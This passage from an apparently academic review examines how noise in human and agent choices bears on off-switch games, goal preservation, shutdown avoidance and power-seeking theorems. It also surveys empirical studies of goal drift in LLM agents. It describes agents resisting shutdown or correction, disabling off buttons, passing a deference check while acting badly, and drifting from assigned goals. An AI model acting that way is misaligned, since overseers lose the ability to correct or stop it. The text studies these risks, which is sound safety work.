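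A designer who cares mainly about the off switch might therefore want the robot to overestimate people. Neth doubts that this would work, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology. An agent that assumed people never mislead anyone would be too handicapped for important uses. A robot that overestimated people would also treat a mistaken approval as proof that a harmful plan was good.

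Misjudging the noise also distorts what the robot learns. Under logit noise, a human who chooses one of two options with probability p prefers it by a margin of β ln(p/(1 − p)), so if the robot's estimate of β is twice the true value, it will infer margins twice as large as they should be. The inferred margin is also sensitive to small changes in her behaviour. If she chooses the option 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent, the margin rises by half, from 4.6β to 6.9β.

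*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that when programs infer what people want from what they do, the results are highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the assumed model of human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the three main models, which include perfect choice and logit noise. None guarantees accurate inferences when people's behaviour is close to the model but doesn't match it exactly.

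A robot can also model the human's noise correctly and still misread her because something else is wrong. In Carey's example, a robot with a sign error dismisses a correct shutdown order as a slip. Hard-coding the robot to obey the order helps only if the robot can't avoid the place where the order takes effect. In a further version, the faulty robot knows that the human might order a shutdown, so it takes another route and she never gets the chance to give the order.

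Milli and her co-authors proposed a safeguard against bad models. The robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because it records both as the same action, it appears to predict the human's orders perfectly. It passes the check, stops deferring, and performs the bad action from then on, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

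Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even when the robot's goals and beliefs are wrong. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. Shutdown then depends less on the robot's opinion of the human, but the incentive must also hold when the robot's goals and beliefs are wrong.

### Robots that may not want advice

Neth argues that deference can fail even without human mistakes, because the argument for it assumes a robot that maximises expected utility. Some designers may want robots that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify an exact one. Agents of both kinds sometimes refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance, may refuse evidence that could mislead it.

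This objection mostly does not apply to the original one-shot game. Waiting for a rational human never turns out worse than the alternatives, so even an extremely cautious robot has no reason not to wait.

Aversion to risk can also make a robot more willing to wait for a fallible human. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. A robot that maximises expected value is indifferent between acting and waiting. A risk-averse robot might instead start from the worst possible result and add each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. It values acting at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. Waiting has a 0.99 chance of giving at least 0 and a 0.81 chance of giving 10, so the robot values it at −10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.81² × 10, or about 6.36. It prefers to wait because the human usually stops the plan when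 it is bad.

Uncertainty about how often the human errs has the opposite effect. If the robot knows only that her error rate is between 1 and 15 per cent, and it prepares for the worst, it assumes 15 per cent and acts without her.

Neth considers the reply that designers could avoid building robots with unusual attitudes to risk and ambiguity. He accepts that this is reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people have these attitudes and might want their assistants to share them. He also sees a general dilemma, because assumptions strong enough to guarantee deference may not describe real robots, and weakening them to cover more robots leaves little guaranteed. A noise tolerance falls in between, because it replaces the assumption of a perfect human with an upper limit on her error rate. Someone still has to show that the limit is realistic and that the robot believes it.

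### A guarantee for noisy users

In one setting, the user's noise makes a guarantee possible under weaker assumptions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems and then decides for herself. None of the systems needs to share her goals, but some weighted average of their goals must be close to hers. For example, if every drug company offers a medical AI that favours its own drugs, the biases can cancel out, so that the average matches what a doctor wants.

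Let all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the largest gap between the user's utility and the weighted average, apart from a constant. During the conversations she honestly reports how good she thinks each action is, and she then chooses with logit noise. In any equilibrium among the providers, her expected utility is at least

U* − 2g − d.

U* is what she would get, with the same noise, from a single system that talked to her in some reference way, such as the way a perfectly aligned system would. d is an upper limit on how much the outcome depends on which provider talks to her that way.

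The proof uses the fact that no provider in an equilibrium can gain by switching to the reference way of talking. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as after a switch. This average can differ from the user's utility by g in each case, which accounts for the 2g. Each provider considers only its own switch, and the different switches may lead the user to choose slightly differently, which accounts for d.

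If the reference way of talking always leaves her estimates of the actions' values within h of the truth, then d is at most exp(4h/β) − 1. More noise lowers this limit because it makes her choices change more gradually with her beliefs. Someone with almost no noise might reverse her decision because of a tiny difference between two conversations. But noise also makes her choose worse actions, which reduces the value she gets by at most β ln A on average when A actions are available. The table gives the limits for ten actions and h = 0.001.

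| β | Loss from noisy choice | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The 2g is added to this. A moderately noisy user therefore gets a better guarantee than a very precise or very erratic one. The guarantee for a perfectly rational user requires a stronger assumption, for instance that an aligned system could teach her exactly which action is best. Her loss is then at most 2g.

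Collina and colleagues present some evidence that g can be small. They used 100 reworded versions of one prompt as imperfect copies of a person's goals, and compared the copies' judgements of ethical scenarios and films with the intended judgements. A weighted average of the copies matched the intended judgements better than any single copy did. They found the same pattern in real polling data.

A small h is harder to justify. It requires, roughly, that what the user knows becomes less informative once she also knows what the AI knows. It also requires long conversations. With ten actions, it takes 60,000 rounds for the paper's formula to guarantee that she and one system will agree to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, though shorter conversations may work in practice.

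The providers must also set their systems' behaviour in advance, and the systems can only talk. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the systems cannot act before the user decides, however often she errs.

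## Goal preservation when the agent chooses imperfectly

A human's mistakes can change what a robot ought to do without changing the robot's goals. But an agent that can rewrite its own program can change its goals by mistake, and its later choices may then serve the wrong goals.

Omohundro argues that a rational agent will guard against changes to its goals, because it needs its later self to share them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Exceptions arise only in unusual situations. A system that had run out of money might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that kept part of its old ones if the alternative was destruction. Even these systems would judge the change by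 the goals they had before it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it has no reason to pursue the means to that goal, so it never fails to pursue the means to a goal it has. The objection concerns what counts as irrational, and it makes little difference to an agent that uses its current goals to rank all its options, including changing those goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, defends the weaker claim that rationality biases an agent with randomly selected desires towards preserving them.

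### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At every step, the agent chooses an action and any policy or utility function to use at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ the whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). How the agent modifies itself depends on how it values that future.

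- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives 1 whatever happens. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this by typing a command, after which it no longer needs to play well.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts it as if its current policy will make all the later choices. It therefore sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and may damage itself by accident.
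- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it knows that the new policy will make the later choices.

By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will serve its original goals equally well. It may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but the changes will be harmless. Self-modification is safe only for an agent that foresees the effects and judges them by its current goals.

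An ignorant agent has no protection from noise, because every possible change is tied with making no change. If it chooses among nine possible changes and no change, then under logit noise it makes no change only one time in ten, however small β is. For a realistic agent, a harmful change is worse than no change by a positive margin, so the agent is unlikely to make it when the noise is small.

However, the theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 an hour forever, which is worth 100 to it when the discount factor γ is 0.99. It could switch to a policy that is identical except that the robot stops working permanently if it ever drops a parcel. A robot that never drops parcels loses nothing by switching. If it drops one every thousand hours on average, the new policy is worth only about 91.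 A robot that foresees its slips will reject the change, but one that thinks it never slips may accept it.

### How a negligible mistake can grow

Tětek and colleagues keep the realistic agent but let it choose slightly badly. At the start, their ε-optimizer has a policy worth at most ε less than the best one. By step t it may have replaced that policy many times. The theorem compares what it can expect from then on with what its original policy would have earned from the same situation. On average, the loss is at most

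min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

To prove the bound, suppose the agent expects to lose δ from step t onwards, measured at step t. Discounting reduces that loss to γ^(t−1)δ when measured from the first step. The agent's whole plan loses at most ε by the same measure, so γ^(t−1)δ is at most ε, and dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the first term. The second term is the most an agent can lose at any time.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent's initial error is 1/10,000 of the maximum value, but the possible loss grows tenfold every 229 steps.

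| Step | Largest possible average loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 230 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 1 |
| 688 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 |

After about 917 steps, the guarantee no longer limits how much the agent can lose. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can lose everything from that point on by describing a series of policies, each of which hands over to the next. The first 917 act perfectly, and all the later ones earn nothing. Measured from the first step, this loss lowers the agent's discounted total by only 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or just under 0.01, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimizer.

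Making ε ten times smaller delays the collapse by only 229 steps. To guarantee an average loss of at most 1 at step 10,000, ε would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The distant collapse is possible because the agent can modify itself. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and whose choices are within ε of the best in every situation, will reconsider at step 918. It will avoid earning nothing, because that would then leave it 100 worse off. The self-modifying agent has already replaced the policy under which it would have made this comparison.

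The bound also holds only on average over possible outcomes. In a version of one of the paper's examples, the agent plans to become useless if it receives a signal at the first step, which happens with probability 0.0001. It would lose 99 in that case, but its average loss is only 0.0099, so the same ε allows an immediate collapse in one case out of 10,000.

### Why errors of knowledge do not compound

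Now suppose the agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It can misjudge the total value of a policy by at most 1. At worst, it undervalues the best policy by 1 and overvalues another by 1, so it loses at most 2 out of 100. This limit is the same at every date because the agent always picks a successor that is perfect by its slightly wrong utility function, so the error doesn't grow.

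An error of choice can corrupt the agent that makes the later choices, whereas an agent that chooses perfectly passes on its errors of knowledge unchanged. But the two errors of 0.01 are not equally serious, because the error of choice is 0.01 in total and the error in the utility function is 0.01 at every step. The possible loss from the error of choice therefore starts 200 times smaller than the possible loss from the utility error, and overtakes it only at about step 528.

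Errors of knowledge can also be disastrous immediately. Suppose an agent believes that each of two actions carries a 1 per cent risk of permanent failure, when in fact one is safe and the other carries a 2 per cent risk. Its beliefs are wrong by only one percentage point, but if it always takes the dangerous action, it loses about two thirds of the available value. An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99 can lose as much as 87 per cent of the available value. Self-modification doesn't make either loss worse.

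### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound assumes that the agent's errors follow the most harmful pattern possible. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying random errors instead, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent can slip into an irreversible change of goals, after which it achieves nothing of value by its original standards. If it slips with probability 0.001 at each step, half of such agents will have changed after about 693 steps. If it has logit noise and the change would lower its expected utility by ten times β, the probability of slipping at each step is about one in 22,000, and half will have changed after about 15,000 steps.

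Both kinds of agent are ε-optimizers for some ε, so the bound applies to them too. The figures below are for γ = 0.99.

| | Trembles of 0.001 | Logit noise, loss of 10β |
|---|---|---|
| ε at the start | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Step at which the bound is empty | 240 | 539 |
| Share of agents changed by then | 21% | 2.4% |

More than 97 per cent of the agents with logit noise still have their original goals when the guarantee for them runs out. The bound is therefore a poor forecast, but it is the right tool for someone who needs a guarantee and can't rule out a harmful pattern of errors.

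Because a change of goals is irreversible, the claim that an agent keeps its original goals forever fails at any constant error rate above zero. The weaker claim that survives is that at each step the agent is much more likely to keep its current goals than to change them.

The growth in the bound also depends on discounting. By the agent's own measure at the start, its total loss never exceeds ε. The later deterioration matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues think designers often will care more, since they may have added discounting only because long-term planning takes too much computation.

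If an agent had a fixed number of steps and valued them all equally, the same proof would limit its loss to ε at every date. But a small ε would then be harder to achieve. An agent that valued 10,000 steps equally and trembled with probability 0.001 would expect only about 1,000 good steps before its goals changed. Its ε would be about 9,000, so the limit would guarantee very little.

### Large jumps and small steps

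Logit noise makes a goal change unlikely only if the agent expects to lose a lot from it. Suppose a heating controller starts with a target of 20 degrees and can rewrite this target once a day. Judged by its current target, the loss from adopting a target d degrees away is 0.1 × d² × β. The loss is therefore 10β for a change of 10 degrees, but only 0.1β for a change of 1 degree. A squared loss is realistic for many goals, because an agent that is already doing the best thing by its own standards loses very little by doing something slightly different.

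Suppose the controller can either keep its target or change it by a fixed amount. The table gives the average number of days until the target is 10 degrees from where it started.

| Size of each change | Cost of one change | Up or down | Up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 10β | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 degrees | 2.5β | 28 | 26 |
| 1 degree | 0.1β | 155 | 21 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.001β | 15,000 | 200 |

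Two changes of 5 degrees take about a month, while a single change of 10 degrees takes decades. After each change the controller evaluates options by its new target, so at 25 degrees it has no more reason to return to 20 than to continue to 30, and it never has to accept a loss of 10β at once.

Very small changes cause slow drift if they can go either way, because they mostly cancel out. Drift is much faster if something always pushes the changes in the same direction, such as tenants who complain only about the cold. An engineer who wants to prevent drift should therefore ask which changes are available and whether anything pushes them one way, as well as how noisy the agent is.

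If the controller instead always judged new targets by the original 20 degrees, then with changes of 1 degree up or down, its target would be within 3 degrees of the original about 97 per cent of the time. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving agents goals about how their goals may change, some of which would pull them towards a stable state. It relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Roughly, if every update brings any two possible sets of goals closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated updates lead to a single set.

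Noise would keep the goals from settling completely, but they could stay close. If each update removed a tenth of the controller's deviation and added a random error of about 1 degree, the typical deviation would level off at 2.3 degrees. Without this correction, it would reach 10 degrees after 100 updates and keep growing. But the agent must not be able to rewrite the correction itself, or the same chain of small changes could weaken it.

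### Correcting an agent that has changed

Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent. If overseers could restore its original goals with probability 0.01 at each step, the agent that trembles with probability 0.001 would have the wrong goals about 9 per cent of the time, and the agent with logit noise less than half a per cent of the time.

But once a serious mistake has changed the agent's goals, Omohundro's argument applies to the new goals, and the agent has reason to preserve them instead of the original ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, and an agent that acquired its goals by accident has the same reason to resist.

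Correction can also be incomplete even when nothing resists it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes AI models that became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when none of it was explicitly harmful. Further safety training helped but did not restore the models to their original level of safety.

An agent might also reduce its own noise. Everitt and colleagues note that agents need to try some random actions to learn about the world, but that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop, because random actions lower its expected utility. It has the same reason to remove its errors. If an agent started with an error rate of 0.001 and halved it every 100 steps, its chance of ever changing its goals by mistake would be about 18 per cent. Tětek and colleagues are less sure that knowing about its own errors would help an agent, because the agent would have to apply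 that knowledge with the same faulty reasoning.

### Goal drift in present AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems keep the goals that people give them or that they give themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new versions, tried them in test conversations, and either adopted one or declared that it had finished. In each of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked.

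Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped the vocabulary of at least one core value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier prompt had included. This does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. One model, for instance, cut its prompt to eight words, treating the rest as unnecessary.

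A further test was closer to the comparison a realistic agent should make. Stroganov took prompt changes that five of the models had made when told to improve, and generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts. Each model, running under its old prompt, then judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. In 76 comparisons, the models preferred the new prompt's answer 18 times and the old prompt's 16 times, and had no consistent preference 42 times. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new prompt's three times, and had no consistent preference seven times.

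By the models' own earlier standards, most of these changes made no clear difference, and logit noise offers almost no protection against them. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models also never considered that a difference between two prompts in their tests might be due to chance. The comparisons measured the quality of answers rather than goals, and there were at most 20 for each model. The models' weights stayed fixed, which may have anchored them. For each of the five models that Stroganov could still test, the values in the final prompts were closer to those the model stated without a prompt than to those of any other model.

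*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. The self-modifying assistants behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, against 833 for the others. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers adjusted the tasks to find failures caused by self-modification. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. A change like this can help with the current task and cause harm only in a later situation, which an agent may not consider when making it.

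Agents that can't rewrite themselves sometimes keep to a goal for a long time. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested AI agents that built computer games over about a thousand model calls each, and found that between 96 and 100 per cent of their work still served the original request. On the largest tasks, the agents strayed mostly in the first quarter of a run, whereas compounding errors would make them stray more as the run went on. Other failures look more like randomly falling into an irreversible state. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which AI models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" and rarely recovers.

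Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, an effect that a calculation based on independent slips would miss. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave AI models a goal such as maximising profit in simulated stock trading, then used news and emails to push them towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some degree. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test, newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But many of them began to drift when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

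## Shutdown avoidance and power-seeking under noise

An agent can pursue its goals only while it is running, so most goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown and changes to its goals. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) turned this idea into a theorem, with six assumptions, about an agent that can influence a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or press it itself, and each choice gives a different probability of shutdown.

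- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between results that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It predicts what it would choose later, and uses those predictions to evaluate its options now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens as a result.

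By the theorem, such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed cuts the chance of shutdown from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Trying is then worth 9.5 and leaving the button alone is worth 9, a margin of 0.5. Under logit noise, an agent with only these two options tries to prevent the press 62 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99.3 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. The agent is more likely to try than not at every β, so the direction of the theorem survives, but the claim that the agent does so "reliably" does not.

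The margin is the reduction in the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of staying on, minus any value the agent loses by preventing shutdown. An agent that values staying on highly could therefore have little reason to interfere if interfering hardly changes its chance of shutdown. The agent needs a margin of 4.6β to prevent the press 99 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and the same five-point reduction, staying on would have to be worth about 92.

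Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. If each step is worth 1, staying on for ever is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The first agent would give up as much as 0.5 to prevent the press, and the second as much as 5. Patience also offsets noise. If prevention takes no sacrifice, the second agent prevents the press 99.3 per cent of the time even when β is 1, the same rate as the first agent when β is 0.1.

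Even when noise makes a single choice uncertain, repeated chances can make it almost certain that an agent will eventually disable its off button. Suppose the first agent, with β = 1, gets five separate chances to disable the button permanently, each with the same margin of 0.5. The probability that it passes up all five is 0.38⁵, or less than 1 per cent.

The agent's own future mistakes can also change what it prefers. The fifth assumption requires it to predict its later choices, and if it does so accurately, it will expect some slips. Suppose running is worth 10 if all goes well, but the agent might cause an accident that subtracts 100. If the chance of an accident is 4 per cent, staying on is worth only 6, and the margin for prevention falls to 0.3. If the chance is above 10 per cent, the agent prefers to be off, and by the theorem it should press its own button.

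### When someone asks the agent to shut down

Thornley's model treats a press of the button as a chance event, so it makes no difference whether people press it for good reasons or by accident. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game, so an agent that receives one may no longer prefer to stay on.

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to an agent unless it leads to a catastrophe, which the agent values at −1,000 and thinks has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. Staying on is then worth about 9 on average. The human asks for shutdown before 90 per cent of catastrophes and, by mistake, in 1 per cent of harmless cases. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 8 per cent and staying on is worth about −73 on average, so the agent should accept shutdown. This remains true until the human mistakenly asks for shutdown in more than about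 9 per cent of harmless cases.

Noise in the agent's own choices leaves some risk that it will interfere with shutdown. If prevention still changes the chance of shutdown by five percentage points, the agent loses about 3.7 by interfering after the request, and with β = 1 it interferes anyway about 2.5 per cent of the time.

This reply to Thornley depends on the agent's goals. If a catastrophe for humans would not set back those goals, the agent can understand the warning perfectly and still have no reason to shut down. The theorem also still holds, because it applies to whatever the agent prefers after hearing the request.

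Thorstad also objects to the sixth assumption, arguing that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying an order. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to button manipulation or to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient without ignoring emphatic warnings of catastrophe.

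With noise, designers would need to give the agent a stronger aversion to interfering. In the original example, an agent that counts interference as a loss of 0.6 should leave the button alone, because it gains only 0.5 by interfering. But its margin is only 0.1, and with β = 1 it interferes 48 per cent of the time. To bring that below 1 per cent, it would have to count interference as a loss of about 5.1. Designers could instead remove the preference for staying on, for instance by training agents to have no preferences between longer and shorter lives.

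### Counting the goals that favour survival

Thornley's theorem assumes the preference for staying on. Turner and colleagues ask how many goals would produce it. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there if it acted optimally for each of a range of goals, averaged over those goals. Suppose the reward in each state is independently and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state, with an expected reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has more power because its expected reward is 2/3.

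The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Considering whole orbits avoids relying on one distribution of goals. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, at least as many members of each orbit favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once can reach only a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

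These results assume optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends some of them to agents that lose at most ε per step on average. If one option gives an optimal agent more power than another, it also gives these agents more power, as long as ε is less than the difference. In the example above, the difference is 2/3 − 1/2, so ε must be below 1/6 of the reward range.

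Turner warns that ε may have to be extremely small in other environments. Turner also warns that the result about behaviour is weaker because several policies may be within ε of the best, and an agent may tend to pick the ones that seek less power. This tendency matters less when the margins are large. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in shutdown or in one of two other states, again with random rewards between 0 and 1. Shutdown is optimal for a third of goals. If ε = 0.1 and every agent chose shutdown whenever it was within ε of optimal, 43 per cent would shut down. Even under this assumption, which favours shutdown as much as possible, ε would have to reach about 0.17 before half of them shut down.

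### Retargetable agents

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favour the first set, rearranging them can make it favour the second.

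Their simplest example reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, giving six utility functions. A perfect agent chooses death under the two functions that assign it 10. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in either function makes the agent choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The swaps therefore turn the two functions that favour death into four different ones that favour survival. In general, if n such swaps each turn settings that favour one set of outcomes into settings that favour another, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

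AI researchers call logit noise "Boltzmann rationality" and call β its temperature. The table gives the probability of survival under perfect choice and at two temperatures. Each row covers two utility functions, because the two remaining utilities can be assigned to the cherry and the apple in either order.

| Utility of death | Perfect choice | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.65 |
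| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.68 |

At a temperature of 1, an agent that values death most dies with probability 0.993. At a temperature of 100, it survives with probability 0.65, because its choice is almost random and two of the three outcomes involve survival. Above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely than death under all six utility functions, compared with four for a perfectly rational agent.

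By that count, noise strengthens the tendency to survive. But the average probability of survival across the six functions is exactly 2/3 at every temperature, because each outcome takes each utility equally often. Noise only makes survival depend less on what the agent wants. A perfect agent always survives if it values death least and never survives if it values death most. At a temperature of 100, the difference between these two cases is about three percentage points.

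The counting argument also covers agents that choose at random, agents that minimise their utility, and satisficers, which pick at random among all outcomes that are good enough. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 always survives if death is worth 0 and survives half the time otherwise. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. So the theorem holds under any amount of this kind of noise, but for the same reason it can't show on its own that an agent will work to stay alive.

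### Random destinations and random steering

All these agents make their mistakes when choosing a final outcome, which they then bring about without difficulty. Noise in individual actions can have the opposite effect. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with five basic actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that picks its first action at random dies four times in five. An agent that picks a final outcome at random and then follows a plan to reach it will usually survive, because most outcomes lie beyond the ladder. They compare the first agent to someone turning a steering wheel at random, and the second to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination.

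If survival takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from five options, an agent acting at random survives about once in ten million attempts. Under logit noise, if the four wrong actions are equally bad, an agent needs a margin of about 4β between the correct action and the others at every step to survive more often than not. This noise weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown, and an agent that becomes more reliable at long tasks also becomes better at avoiding shutdown.

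Turner and Tadepalli similarly expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable in general. DQN, an older algorithm, never leaves the game's first room, so rearranging the rewards can't send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later one, finds much more of the game and is therefore easier to retarget.

An agent's limitations can reverse which option gives it more power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a choice of two final states. Going right leads to a choice of three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10 to the power of ten billion. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect agent expects 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that can't find those two actions expects only 1/2 on the right, so it has more power on the left. Under logit noise, an agent would choose one of those actions more than half the time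 only if its value exceeded that of the others by about 23 billion β.

### Agents whose goals come from training

Designers don't pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

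Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one of these goals at random and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It can't get back from there to any state it saw in training. They also assume that the rewards of unvisited states don't affect which actions were best in training, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of s and some room a reward of r, with no negative rewards anywhere. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can keep returning to the room, for a discounted total of V visits, where V is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, s is at least rV. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth r and the room is worth sV, so the agent should avoid shutdown. If there are n such rooms, each swap produces a different goal, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals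 favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine rooms.

The proof uses optimality to define the agent's policy, to decide which goals fit its training, and to predict its choice in the new situation, but approximate optimality is enough for all three. The same swaps work under a looser definition of fit, such as losing at most ε in training. In the new situation, shutdown leads the best plan for carrying on by at most s − rV before the swap and trails it by at least sV − r afterwards. The second bound is larger by (s + r)(V − 1). For instance, if s is 10, r is 1 and V is 5, a lead of at most 5 becomes a deficit of at least 49. If the agent chooses between these two options with logit noise, it therefore avoids shutdown after the swap at least as reliably as it chose shutdown before, for any β.

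Later mistakes are a greater threat because they can reduce V. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the room and stays there makes 100 discounted visits. If it has a 10 per cent chance at each step of accidentally leaving for good, it makes about 9. If it also has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the room, V is about 0.9, and the argument no longer works for that room.

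Thorstad objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one, and adding more ways to misbehave hardly changes this. Training might similarly teach an agent to honour shutdown requests in unfamiliar situations.

If training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the guaranteed share of agents that avoid shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + w). With nine rooms and w = 100, it falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the simplifying assumptions they would like to see relaxed, and Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. Estimating w for real systems would take empirical evidence, because it can't be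 derived from the theorem or the snake example.

### Doubts about goals and doubts about choices

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions counting arguments more generally with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. Once the agent enters, it can never leave and does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states an option leads to is little evidence of whether the agent will choose it, and the same is true when the option is ordinary shutdown.

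Under logit noise, extra options attract a very noisy agent simply because there are more of them, but they attract a more precise agent only if one of them is better. In the Pac-Man example, suppose death is replaced with eight dreams, each worth 0 to an agent that values the cherry at 10 and the apple at 5. The agent avoids the dreams only 21 per cent of the time at a temperature of 100, but more than 99.9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

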